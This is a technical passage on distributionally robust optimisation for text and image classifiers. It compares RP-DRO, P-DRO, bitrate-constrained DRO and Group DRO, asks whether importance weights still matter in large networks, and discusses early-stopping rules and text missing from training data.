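A rare group may also be missing from a batch. The two rare groups in BiasedSST together make up 5% of the training data, so a batch of eight contains neither with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. Suppose the adversary has learned exactly the right scores. In a batch without rare examples, every common example gets a ratio of 1, almost twice the correct 0.53. In a batch with one rare example, that example gets 73% of the weight, a ratio of 5.8. Averaged over all batches of eight, the rare examples receive only 25% of the weight when they should receive 50%.

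The table gives this calculation for other batch sizes, next to the accuracies that Michel and colleagues measured on BiasedSST with τ = 0.1, averaged over three runs.

| Batch size | Chance that no rare example is present | Weight on rare examples (correct: 50%) | Measured robust accuracy | Measured average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 16% | 37.50 ± 2.37% | 92.32% |
| 8 | 66% | 25% | 38.08 ± 2.06% | 91.61% |
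| 16 | 44% | 35% | 41.67 ± 3.53% | 91.24% |
| 32 | 19% | 42% | 42.32 ± 0.72% | 89.77% |
| 64 | 4% | 46% | 44.15 ± 6.83% | 88.30% |
| 128 | 0.1% | 48% | 42.25 ± 7.90% | 88.21% |

Robust accuracy rises and average accuracy falls as the batches grow, as one would expect if small batches shift the weights back towards ERM. The drop from a batch size of 64 to 128 is far smaller than the spread between runs. Most of the loss in robust accuracy occurs at batch sizes below 16, and text classifiers usually train on larger batches. A group that makes up 0.5% of the data would need batches ten times as large for the same protection.

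ERM has a robust accuracy of 32.97% in this experiment, but only 2.15% in the main results on the same dataset. Michel and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from how they selected the models. The gain over ERM here is therefore about 5 points at a batch size of 4 and 11 points at 64, much less than the main results suggest.

### Results on four datasets

The main experiments use BiasedSST, the FDCL18 tweets and two image collections, Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the task is to distinguish land birds from water birds, and most birds appear against a matching background. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data.

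On BiasedSST and the photographs, the adversary has the same architecture as the classifier, which is a small recurrent network for BiasedSST and a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for the photographs. On FDCL18, the classifier is BERT and the adversary is DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. Michel and colleagues gave both players the same learning rate and tuned only τ, choosing from four values. Apart from Oracle DRO, no method used group labels, even for validation. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs and the average accuracy in brackets.

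| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.15 ± 0.97 (95.09) | 19.57 ± 7.00 (81.56) | 68.32 ± 2.02 (89.23) | 40.33 ± 2.29 (95.89) |
| Chi-squared DRO | 4.65 ± 1.61 (95.10) | 15.70 ± 2.56 (81.55) | 68.54 ± 0.65 (89.56) | 41.78 ± 2.03 (95.87) |
| CVaR | 24.42 ± 6.82 (89.03) | 11.19 ± 7.64 (69.19) | 44.71 ± 14.27 (71.94) | 36.00 ± 7.50 (94.63) |
| KL DRO | 28.11 ± 2.16 (92.45) | 17.54 ± 6.41 (81.20) | 72.21 ± 0.95 (90.54) | 43.33 ± 3.58 (95.72) |
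| P-DRO | 34.98 ± 9.39 (84.21) | 30.25 ± 10.13 (79.91) | – | – |
| RP-DRO | 50.70 ± 7.33 (86.60) | 53.52 ± 1.66 (76.62) | 73.49 ± 3.01 (90.15) | 55.78 ± 9.15 (93.10) |
| Oracle DRO | 67.71 ± 3.03 (77.91) | 55.23 ± 3.97 (72.43) | 85.60 ± 0.95 (89.12) | 89.22 ± 0.90 (92.59) |

RP-DRO has the highest robust accuracy on every dataset among the methods without group labels. Its best result is on FDCL18, where it comes within two points of the oracle, keeps a higher average accuracy, and varies much less between runs than P-DRO. On Waterbirds, it leads KL DRO by 1.3 points with a standard deviation of 3, so the two are indistinguishable. On CelebA, it beats KL DRO by about 12 points but remains 33 points behind the oracle, so it evidently misses much of the information in the group labels.

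These gains came with a loss of average accuracy relative to ERM of 8.5 points on BiasedSST, 4.9 on FDCL18 and 2.8 on CelebA. There was no loss on Waterbirds.

RP-DRO's worst-group accuracy of 50.70% on BiasedSST is no better than random guessing, which would give about 50% in every group of a two-label task. The result is an achievement only because RP-DRO's average accuracy is still 86.60%.

Some of RP-DRO's lead over P-DRO may come from model selection. Michel and colleagues selected the RP-DRO models by error rate instead of log loss because this worked better in preliminary tests, whereas the P-DRO figures are identical to those in the 2021 paper. Selection matters a great deal on FDCL18, where using group labels to select models had raised P-DRO to 47.61%. RP-DRO does better than that even without group labels, so selection can't account for the whole difference.

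### Why a less exact adversary can do better

Nonparametric DRO performs worse than RP-DRO, even though it computes the worst-case weights for a given batch directly, while RP-DRO relies on what its network has learned so far. This would be surprising if the worst case were the right target. Michel and colleagues suggest this happens because free weights follow individual hard or mislabelled examples more readily than a network does.

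To test this, they replaced a growing share of the BiasedSST training labels with random ones. With 10% noise, the nonparametric methods lost about 20 points of accuracy, from roughly 85% to 65%, while RP-DRO lost about 5. (All methods fell to chance at 50% noise. This suggests that the experiment flipped the labels, since drawing them at random would leave three quarters of them correct.)

These figures are average accuracy. Robust accuracy would have been misleading, because the nonparametric classifiers quickly approached 50% in every group as the noise increased, and a classifier that guesses is equally accurate in every group. RP-DRO declined more slowly in all groups. But Michel notes that RP-DRO's robust accuracy also appeared to suffer under noise in an earlier version of the experiment. The test therefore shows that RP-DRO is better at keeping a classifier working when labels are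 wrong, but gives less evidence about whether it still protects the rare groups.

Michel and colleagues also looked at which validation examples would get the most weight after one pass through the data. They counted positive reviews that begin with "so ,", which make up about 2.5% of the data. These reviews filled 26% of the tenth that the RP-DRO adversary weighted most, compared with 9.19% of the tenth with the highest losses. A group of this size can fill at most about a quarter of any tenth, so nearly all of these reviews were in the adversary's top tenth.

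The comparison covers only one of the two rare groups, so it is less favourable than it looks. Negative reviews without the opener are just as rare as positive reviews with it. Michel and colleagues print the ten examples with the highest losses. Five are negative reviews without the opener, for instance "that's a cheat," and a sixth is a positive review with it. So six of the ten come from the 5% of the data that DRO should find, although the paper describes them as individually difficult examples. The adversary's top ten examples are all positive reviews with the opener. The adversary had found one rare group very cleanly, at a single early checkpoint, while the highest losses were spread over both groups.

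The argument about noise also has a gap. Wrong labels look random only without the review's text. The adversary sees both the text and the label, so if it can learn to classify reviews, it can also learn to recognise labels that contradict the text. Having to learn this at the same time as the classifier may be what holds it back.

An earlier method gives some support to this doubt. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, proposed ARL, in which a network maps each example and its label to a number f between 0 and 1, and the weight is

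λ_i = 1 + n · f_i / Σ_j f_j

These weights average 2, so the density ratio is λ/2 and never falls below one half. Every example stays in training, but at least half the total weight is always distributed as in p. On BiasedSST, this would just about allow the balanced mixture and would exclude any test set made up of a single rare group.

Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels in Adult, a dataset for predicting income. They compared ARL with chi-squared DRO, setting DRO's smallest group at 20% of the data. The two methods performed almost equally well until 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that, DRO deteriorated sharply. ARL, the method with the learned adversary, also got worse as the noise increased. Unlike in the BiasedSST test, it had an advantage over DRO only under heavy noise.

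Their results on clean data depended on whether the network's inputs contained information about the neglected groups, because a ratio network can't raise the weight of a group it can't identify. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. ARL raised the AUC from 0.875 to 0.942 for the smallest group in Adult, but lowered it slightly, from 0.674 to 0.658, for the worst group in COMPAS. A linear model could predict race from the other features and the label with an accuracy of 90% in Adult but only 61% in COMPAS. These accuracies also depend on how unequal the groups are in size, so they are only a rough guide to how much information about race the inputs contain.

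### Giving the adversary more time

A large network can fit almost any function of its training examples, so in principle the RP-DRO adversary should eventually reproduce the nonparametric weights, including their noise. Michel and colleagues think it fails to do so because the classifier keeps changing while the adversary learns.

They tested this on an artificial problem with two domains, similar to the one they had used for P-DRO. The adversary was either linear or a network with two or four hidden units. Robust accuracy fell when the adversary took extra gradient steps between updates of the classifier, and it fell further with more steps and larger networks.

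This is awkward for DRO theory, in which solving the inner maximisation better should improve the result. However, the training curves suggest that the cause is oscillation, which is a simpler explanation than overfitting to noise. With a linear adversary, runs with one adversary step per classifier step consistently settled at equal accuracy on the two domains, while runs with 100 adversary steps per classifier step swung back and forth and didn't converge. A fully trained adversary moves its weight to whatever the classifier currently gets wrong, the classifier then corrects this at the expense of the other domain, and the weight moves back. With larger adversaries, training was also unstable and sometimes ended at a worse solution. So extra steps do lower robust accuracy here, but the experiment doesn't show that they do so by bringing the adversary to the nonparametric weights. The work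 doesn't include the same test on text with a full-sized adversary.

Either way, the stated uncertainty set no longer determines the resulting classifier. Two people could use the same set and get different classifiers because one used a larger adversary or a higher learning rate. The guarantee is also weaker, because a half-trained adversary underestimates the maximum expected loss over the set. For the five sentences at τ = 1, the worst-case distribution has an expected loss of 2.39, but an adversary that still weights the sentences equally would give a loss of 1. A low training loss in RP-DRO may therefore mean that the classifier is robust or that the adversary is weak.

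### Limiting the adversary by design

If the adversary works because it is limited, the limit can be made explicit. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) limits the information needed to specify the weights. The adversary chooses a distribution over weighting functions whose KL divergence from a fixed prior is at most γ. With a uniform prior, picking one of 1,024 simple rules, such as "the background is water", takes 10 bits, while picking one of all the subsets of 10,000 examples takes 10,000 bits. A low limit therefore allows groups with a simple description and excludes arbitrary collections of examples.

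In practice, the adversary is a small network, or a single linear layer with a penalty on the size of its parameters. It takes the classifier's internal features and the label as input and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for the linear-layer version, in per cent and averaged over five runs. JTT is a simpler method that trains one model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

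| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| JTT | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

Constraining the adversary closes most of the gap between CVaR and Group DRO. These figures aren't comparable with those for RP-DRO, since CVaR scores 64.7% on CelebA here and 36.0% in Michel and colleagues' table. JTT does just as well on clean data without an adversary. But with random label noise added to Waterbirds and CelebA, the learned adversary clearly outperformed both JTT and CVaR.

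The same paper repeats the test of the most heavily weighted tenth on two datasets, after every pass through the data. Bitrate-constrained DRO consistently put a larger share of true minority examples into that tenth than CVaR did. As the researchers loosened the constraint, the share fell towards CVaR's. This is better evidence than a result from a single checkpoint, because it links the improvement to the constraint.

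The accompanying theory is less helpful for large networks. It bounds the error in the estimated worst-case loss by a quantity that grows with √(γ/n), so a smaller γ, which limits the adversary more tightly, should lower the bound. But the same square root also contains a term proportional to the number of parameters in the classifier. With millions of parameters, reducing γ from 10,000 to 10 hardly changes the bound.

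The network can also form groups instead of weighting single examples. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to give each example a probability of belonging to each of several groups, so that the worst group's loss is as high as possible. The classifier then trains on those groups much as in topic CVaR. Paranjape and colleagues report 8% higher accuracy on average on known worst groups than earlier methods for discovering groups.

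Patterns are also easier for people to see in groups than in weights on single examples. In sentence-pair data, annotators found a group in which pairs containing antonyms tended to be labelled "contradiction", a cue that nobody had listed beforehand. The two players in AGRO take turns, each training on a series of batches while the other stays fixed. A learned adversary can evidently work without simultaneous updates, then, when the number of groups restricts it.

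### The cost of a second network

Michel and colleagues say RP-DRO's main drawback is the extra computation. When the adversary has the same architecture as the classifier, every training step runs and updates two networks, which roughly doubles the work, though RP-DRO still needs less computation than P-DRO. The adversary is used only in training, so it adds nothing to the computation needed to run the finished classifier. As one remedy, they propose that the two networks share parameters. Bitrate-constrained DRO already does something similar by placing a small adversary on top of the classifier's features.

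No published work appears to have tested a network that outputs a ratio for each example on a model larger than BERT. Recent work on language models uses simpler adversaries. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts training problems into bins by difficulty and keeps one weight per bin, with a cap. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) adjusts one weight per text domain while continuing to pretrain a model with 1.3 billion parameters, in what it calls a preliminary experiment. Outside language modelling, *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses adversarial weights for single examples, but it stores them in a list, with no network to make similar examples get similar weights.

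Other researchers have gone back to generative adversaries. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) defines the uncertainty set as all the distributions a diffusion model can generate while its training loss on the real data stays below a limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) extends the idea to other generative models. Such an adversary can produce examples that have zero probability under p, which no ratio network can do.

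## Whether the weights change what a large network learns

DRO assumes that a model trained on a weighted loss will differ from one trained on the plain average, however the adversary computes the weights. This is clearly true for a small model. If a model must predict the same number for two examples with targets 0 and 1, the best prediction under squared loss is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.9 when the second example has nine times the weight of the first. The model can't fit both examples, so the weights determine how large its error is on each.

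A network that can predict a separate number for each example has no such conflict, because it can reach zero loss on both. With positive weights, the weighted loss is zero exactly when every individual loss is zero, so all positive weightings, including the equal weights of ERM, have the same zero-loss solutions. A large network usually has many such solutions, and they can give different answers on new inputs. The weights then matter only if they affect which solution training reaches.

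### Where gradient descent ends up

Suppose a linear model has three parameters that start at zero, and two training inputs, (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and (0, 1, 1) with target −1. The parameters (1, −1, 0) and (0, −2, 1) both fit the examples exactly. But each gradient step under squared loss only adds multiples of the two inputs to the parameters, and the example weights only change the size of those multiples. The parameters therefore always have the form a · (1, 0, 1) + b · (0, 1, 1), and every weighting that brings the loss to zero leads to the only zero-loss solution of that form, (1, −1, 0), where a = 1 and b = −1.

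Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the model's score in favour of the right label. This loss never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing and only their direction can settle. For large margins the loss is close to exp(−m), and

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by log 10, about 2.30. This is a lot when margins are around 1 and very little when they are around 100.

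Suppose a positive example has only feature A, a negative example has only feature B, and the positive one has a weight of 10. If the loss at margin m is exp(−m) and the steps are very small, then after training time t (the number of steps times the step size) the positive example's margin is u = log(1 + 10t) and the negative example's is v = log(1 + t).

| Training time | Margin u (weight 10) | Margin v (weight 1) | u/v |
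|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 4.62 | 2.40 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 6.91 | 1.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.12 | 13.82 | 1.17 |

A new input with one unit of A and two units of B has a score of u − 2v. Under ERM, u = v and the score is negative throughout. With the weight, the score is 1.01 at time 1 and −0.18 at time 10, so the weight changes the prediction at first, but further training reverses the change.

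The limit, with u/v = 1, is the max-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given size. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that gradient descent converges to this direction under any positive weights if a linear model can separate the training data. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why: a weight of 3 is the same as having three copies of an example, and copies don't change the smallest margin. But the table shows that the effect of the weights fades slowly, with the upweighted margin still 17% larger after a million units of training time.

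### Real networks trained for a long time

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the same thing happens in real networks. They trained a convolutional network on 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs for 1,000 passes, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relationship to that number.

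The differently weighted networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. This comparison slightly overstates the agreement between weightings, because each one's label was a majority vote over nine seeds, which removes much of the random variation. Flipping 5% of the training labels made no meaningful difference, since the network could still fit them all.

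When they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the weights faded too. But the models with the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so they stop long before the effect has worn off.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This fits the calculation above, where the weights lose their effect only because the margins keep growing. But Byrd and Lipton point out that the strength of the penalty then determines how much a weight of 10 counts, and that the density ratio is no help in choosing that strength.

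When Byrd and Lipton removed some training images of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. Removing an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the network no longer has to fit it.

### Group DRO needs a network that cannot fit everything

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO usually doesn't avoid the problem, even though it raises a group's weight for as long as that group's loss stays high. They fine-tuned standard image networks and BERT in three ways: with the usual settings until the networks fitted nearly all the training data, with a much stronger L2 penalty, and for only a few passes through the data. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

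| Setting | Data | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Usual | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Usual | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
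| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, even the worst group has almost no training loss left, so the adversary can barely raise the loss by reweighting the groups. The network fits the rare groups in training but fails on new examples of them. On Waterbirds, however, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 17 points higher than that of ordinary training, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. Perfect training accuracy requires only that every margin be positive, so the weights may still have been affecting the network when training ended.

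Regularisation alone doesn't protect rare groups. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty reduced ERM's accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 21.3%. A network that can't fit every training example has to make some errors, and with ERM most of them fall on the smallest groups. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly, and the improvement carries over to new examples because the regularised network behaves similarly on training and test data.

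The penalties in these experiments were 1,000 times the usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. For BERT on MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, not a stronger penalty.

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise less well than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before choosing the worst group, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,600. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

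Much of the benefit doesn't require an adversary. In another comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation for each method and included a baseline that samples equally from every group.

| Data | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieves almost nine tenths of Group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy on the photographs. It does worse than ERM on MultiNLI, where only the adaptive weights help.

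### A proof for a whole class of methods

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory from fixed weights to weights that change during training. Their class of generalised reweighting methods includes any method that weights each example at every step and then reduces the weighted loss, so it covers ERM, fixed weights and the usual forms of DRO.

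For linear models with squared loss, the proof generalises the three-parameter example. If the training inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero, the final parameters depend on the inputs, the targets and the starting point, but not on the weights. For neural networks with squared loss, the result needs more conditions:

- Each example's weight settles at a constant above zero.
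- The network is fully connected and extremely wide.
- The learning rate is small, and training continues indefinitely.
- The gradients of the network's output at the different training inputs are linearly independent when training starts.

The parameters of such a wide network stay close to their starting values, so it behaves almost like a linear model. On any new input of bounded size, its prediction differs from the ERM network's by at most a constant times width^(−1/4). Making the network 16 times wider halves this bound.

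An L2 penalty changes little unless it prevents the network from fitting the training data. If the penalised network's training loss stays below ε, its predictions differ from unpenalised ERM's by at most a constant times √ε, plus a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. This agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues observed.

The results for the logistic loss are weaker. For linear models, any weights that converge to positive values again lead to the max-margin direction. For wide networks, the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down, so Zhai and colleagues prove a result only for networks with an L2 penalty. It guarantees that the network gives an input the same label as the unweighted max-margin solution if that solution's confidence on the input exceeds a constant times 1/√(−log 2ε), where ε is the training loss. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001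 lowers this threshold by only about a third, so many inputs near the boundary could still get different labels.

How well DRO meets the condition on the weights depends on the uncertainty set. With a KL penalty at a fixed temperature, the factors exp(loss/τ) all approach 1 as the losses approach zero, so the method approaches ERM. CVaR gives many examples zero weight at each step, and these examples can change from step to step. The theorem for linear models with squared loss still applies if CVaR brings every loss to zero, but the classification theorems do not apply because they require weights that stay above zero.

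The experiment accompanying the linear theorem uses six images of handwritten digits. ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters, even with a weak L2 penalty, but not with one 100 times stronger. This confirms the mathematics but gives little information about networks used in practice. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping lets reweighting beat ERM on some easy tasks, but they cite two large benchmark studies in which reweighting methods mostly failed to improve on ERM even with early stopping.

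### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is the loss function and not the size of the network. The weights fade because the logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly:

loss(m) = 1/(m − (β − 1))^α for m ≥ β

For margins below β, the loss is an ordinary decreasing one, such as a scaled logistic loss. With α = β = 1, the loss on a correctly classified example with a margin m above 1 is 1/m. A weight of 10 makes it 10/m, which is the same as dividing the margin by 10. This division has the same relative effect at any margin, whereas the logistic loss turns the weight into a fixed subtraction from the margin, which becomes negligible as margins grow.

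In the example with features A and B, the ratio u/v now tends to the cube root of 10, about 2.15, instead of 1. The input with one unit of A and two of B therefore keeps its positive label no matter how long training lasts.

Because of the cube root, a weight of 1,000 makes one margin only ten times the other, so the ordinary density ratio may be too small a weight. Wang and colleagues prove something similar for two classes, one τ times as common as the other. With α = 1, a weight of about τ³ on the rare class lets the test error on balanced data go to zero in settings where the max-margin classifier is wrong at least one time in eight. The proof covers linear classifiers with far more dimensions than examples.

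If the weights are the cubes of the density ratios, the weighted training loss no longer estimates the loss on the intended test distribution, and DRO's guarantee that the training objective bounds the test loss doesn't apply.

Wang and colleagues also trained unregularised networks beyond perfect training accuracy. One task had ten cats for every dog, and the other used a small sample of CelebA with only 33 images in its rarest group. With weights, the new loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than the logistic loss. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 increased the gain but had almost no effect with the logistic loss. Early stopping improved test accuracy with both losses, and the new loss still matched or beat the logistic one.

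The results were closer against other methods designed for imbalanced data. One of these methods, another loss, reached 58.6% on cats and dogs with settings from its published range, but a wider search raised this by 10 points, and it then beat the new loss by 2 points. Discarding examples from the larger classes was also a strong baseline, which fits Byrd and Lipton's finding. All these tests were on two-class image classification, so they don't show how the loss would perform on text.

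### Language models trained for one pass

Language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining data about once, whereas the classifiers above were trained on theirs many times. There are good reasons to expect weights to keep their effect in one-pass training, but these reasons are inferred from how the training works, not from experiments.

A language model's loss doesn't go to zero. If "The film was" is followed equally often by "good" and "bad", no model can have an average loss below 0.69 on the next word unless it has memorised which word came next in each document. Memorising doesn't help in a single pass over the data, because the network computes the loss on each document before training on it. Sagawa and colleagues make the related point, in passing, that trade-offs between losses arise naturally in generative modelling.

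Weights can also change what the best model is. If sentences with "good" get a density ratio of 1.5 and those with "bad" get 0.5, the best probability for "good" rises from 50% to 75%. With unlimited data, the best model of text weighted by r is q, so the effect of the weights can't disappear.

The weights have less effect on what the model learns when a text's opening words already identify its group, for the same reason that weights depending only on the covariates may achieve little with a flexible model. For example, giving Turkish text more weight than German only changes how much of the model's training and capacity goes to Turkish, and a large enough model with plenty of text in both languages might learn both well anyway.

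A single pass is also a short training run, and in the table of margins the weight mattered most at the start. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) similarly reports that, with a finite number of steps, weights affect generalisation through the margins and through how well they match the training data to the test distribution. For a document that appears once, a weight of 5 means a step five times as large, so its effect also depends on the learning rate at that step.

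The small-scale gains from topic CVaR on Yelp reviews are consistent with this reasoning. In fine-tuning, however, a large language model can fit a few thousand examples completely after enough passes, and the effect of the weights could then fade as it did for BERT.

### When to stop without group labels

Early stopping requires a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is to keep the version of the model with the lowest average error on validation data, but this favours models that neglect rare groups. For P-DRO, Michel and colleagues use the adversaries from training to choose the classifier. Their rule, called Minmax, works as follows:

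1. After each pass through the data, save the classifier and the adversary.
2. Compute each adversary's weights q_ψ/q_ψ0 on the validation examples, and reject the adversary if its estimated KL divergence from p exceeds log 10, the value that admits any tenth of the data.
3. For each classifier, find the highest weighted validation loss under the remaining adversaries. These include the initial one, whose weights are all 1.
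4. Keep the classifier for which this highest loss is lowest.

An exact version would train a new adversary to its optimum for every saved classifier, which would be far too slow. The saved adversaries require no extra training, because P-DRO trains them anyway.

The table shows why the rejection step matters, using invented losses for two classifiers.

| | Initial adversary | Moderate adversary | Extreme adversary (KL above log 10) |
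|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 3.40 |

Classifier 1 has the lower average loss. Minmax without the limit also selects it, because its worst-case loss is 3.00 and classifier 2's is 3.40. This is the wrong choice if the extreme adversary has put all its weight on a few mislabelled sentences. With the limit, the worst-case losses are 1.10 for classifier 1 and 0.60 for classifier 2, so minmax selects classifier 2.

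Keeping every classifier and adversary takes a lot of memory, so Michel and colleagues use a greedy form. They store only the best classifier so far and compare it with each new one under all the adversaries seen up to then. This comparison needs only the adversaries' weights on the validation examples, so they don't need to store the adversary networks. The greedy form can discard a classifier that a later adversary would have shown to be better.

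The table compares the rules on BiasedSST, using accuracy on the worst validation group.

| Stopping rule | Robust validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average error | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| Minmax, no KL limit | 25.22 ± 13.01% |
| Minmax with KL limit | 31.30 ± 10.07% |
| Greedy Minmax with KL limit | 32.17 ± 11.20% |
| Oracle (worst-group error) | 50.95 ± 5.01% |

Stopping by average error loses all of P-DRO's gain. Minmax stopping recovers more than half of the gain that oracle stopping does, and its greedy form is not noticeably worse. The KL limit seems to help, but its 6-point gain is smaller than the standard deviations. The oracle figure is somewhat optimistic because the stopping point is chosen on the same validation examples used for the scores in the table.

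The size of the remaining gap depends on k, the number of batches over which P-DRO averages its normaliser. Michel and colleagues state that these runs used k = 5, but their appendix lists the same figures under k = 10. For k = 5, the appendix gives 44.74% with greedy Minmax and 50.43% with the oracle, a gap of 6 points instead of 19. P-DRO evidently produced an equally good classifier with either value of k, but greedy Minmax was much better at finding it when k = 5.

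The exact KL limit appears less critical, since values between log 5 and log 20 all seemed to work, though it mattered more when the adversary had a high learning rate. The selection rule made little difference when choosing between hyper-parameter settings, where Minmax pools the adversaries from both runs. Robust accuracy was 31.03% when Michel and colleagues chose by average error, 35.65% with Minmax and the KL limit, and 38.26% with the oracle, all with standard deviations above 11 points.

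Minmax selects a classifier using the same adversaries that trained it, so if none of them ever raised the weight of a rare group, a classifier that fails on that group can still look robust.

### How validation labels change a comparison

Labelling the groups in a small validation set takes much less work than labelling all the training data. Michel and colleagues got much higher robust accuracy on FDCL18 when they used such labels to select models. The table compares the methods and adds their average accuracy, in per cent.

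| Method | Robust accuracy, no labels | Robust accuracy, validation labels | Average accuracy, no labels | Average accuracy, validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 19.57 | 34.07 | 81.56 | 78.78 |
| Topic CVaR | 16.48 | 34.82 | 80.49 | 79.59 |
| Nonparametric DRO, KL limit | 17.54 | 43.13 | 81.20 | 69.51 |
| P-DRO | 30.25 | 47.61 | 79.91 | 74.82 |

(The method in the second row actually runs Group DRO's update on LDA topics, as Michel and colleagues later clarified.)

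Without validation labels, nonparametric DRO is 2 points below ERM. With them, it is 9 points above, although its average accuracy drops by almost 12 points. ERM with the labels also beats P-DRO without them, because the labels add 14.5 points to ERM, while P-DRO without labels gains 10.7 points over ERM without labels.

Comparing methods across papers is therefore risky. Comparing nonparametric DRO with group labels to ERM without them would suggest a gain of almost 24 points (26 − 2), but well over half of it would come from the labels. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, equal sampling and Group DRO fairly, because for each method they kept the version of the model with the best accuracy on the worst validation group. However, anyone without any group labels may not be able to reach the accuracies they report.

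## Test text that the training data never contained

Better stopping rules and validation labels help a model perform better on groups that are rare in its training data, but they don't help with text that is missing altogether. If a company trains a classifier on English reviews and then starts selling in Turkey, reweighting the English reviews cannot produce Turkish ones, whether the weights come from losses, topics or a network.

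### The distribution and the sample

The distribution q must give zero probability to any text that has zero probability under p, the true training distribution. But the weights apply only to the n examples drawn from p, which may not include every kind of text that p can produce. Suppose one review in 10,000 uses a certain dialect. The dialect has positive probability under p, so an uncertainty set can contain distributions in which it is more common. But a sample of 10,000 reviews has a 37% chance of containing no reviews in the dialect, in which case the adversary cannot upweight it.

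A test sentence doesn't have to appear in the training data. Oren and colleagues point out that their subpopulation assumption concerns overlap between distributions, and that none of their Yelp test sentences were in the training set. As in any training, the network has to generalise from its training sentences to new ones of the same kind.

A sample also can't show whether p excludes a kind of text or only makes it very rare. In a large web crawl, every kind of text may have some probability. But if a language makes up one billionth of the data, a test set entirely in that language has a KL divergence of log 10⁹ from p, or about 20.7. An uncertainty set large enough to include that test set would also include any other billionth of the data, even the worst junk. So in practice, very rare text is almost as hard to cover as missing text.

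Older language models, which counted short word sequences, had a similar problem with finite samples because they gave zero probability to any sequence that wasn't in the sample. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Distributionally Robust Optimization with q-Norm Ambiguity Sets* (Izunaga, Kurihara and colleagues, 2025) shows that DRO can fix this if the set limits differences between probabilities instead of their ratios. Suppose three words have observed frequencies of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the adversary can change them by 0.2 in total. It can move 0.1 from the first word to the third, and the best prediction under the log loss is then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A KL limit around the observed frequencies would leave the third word at zero.

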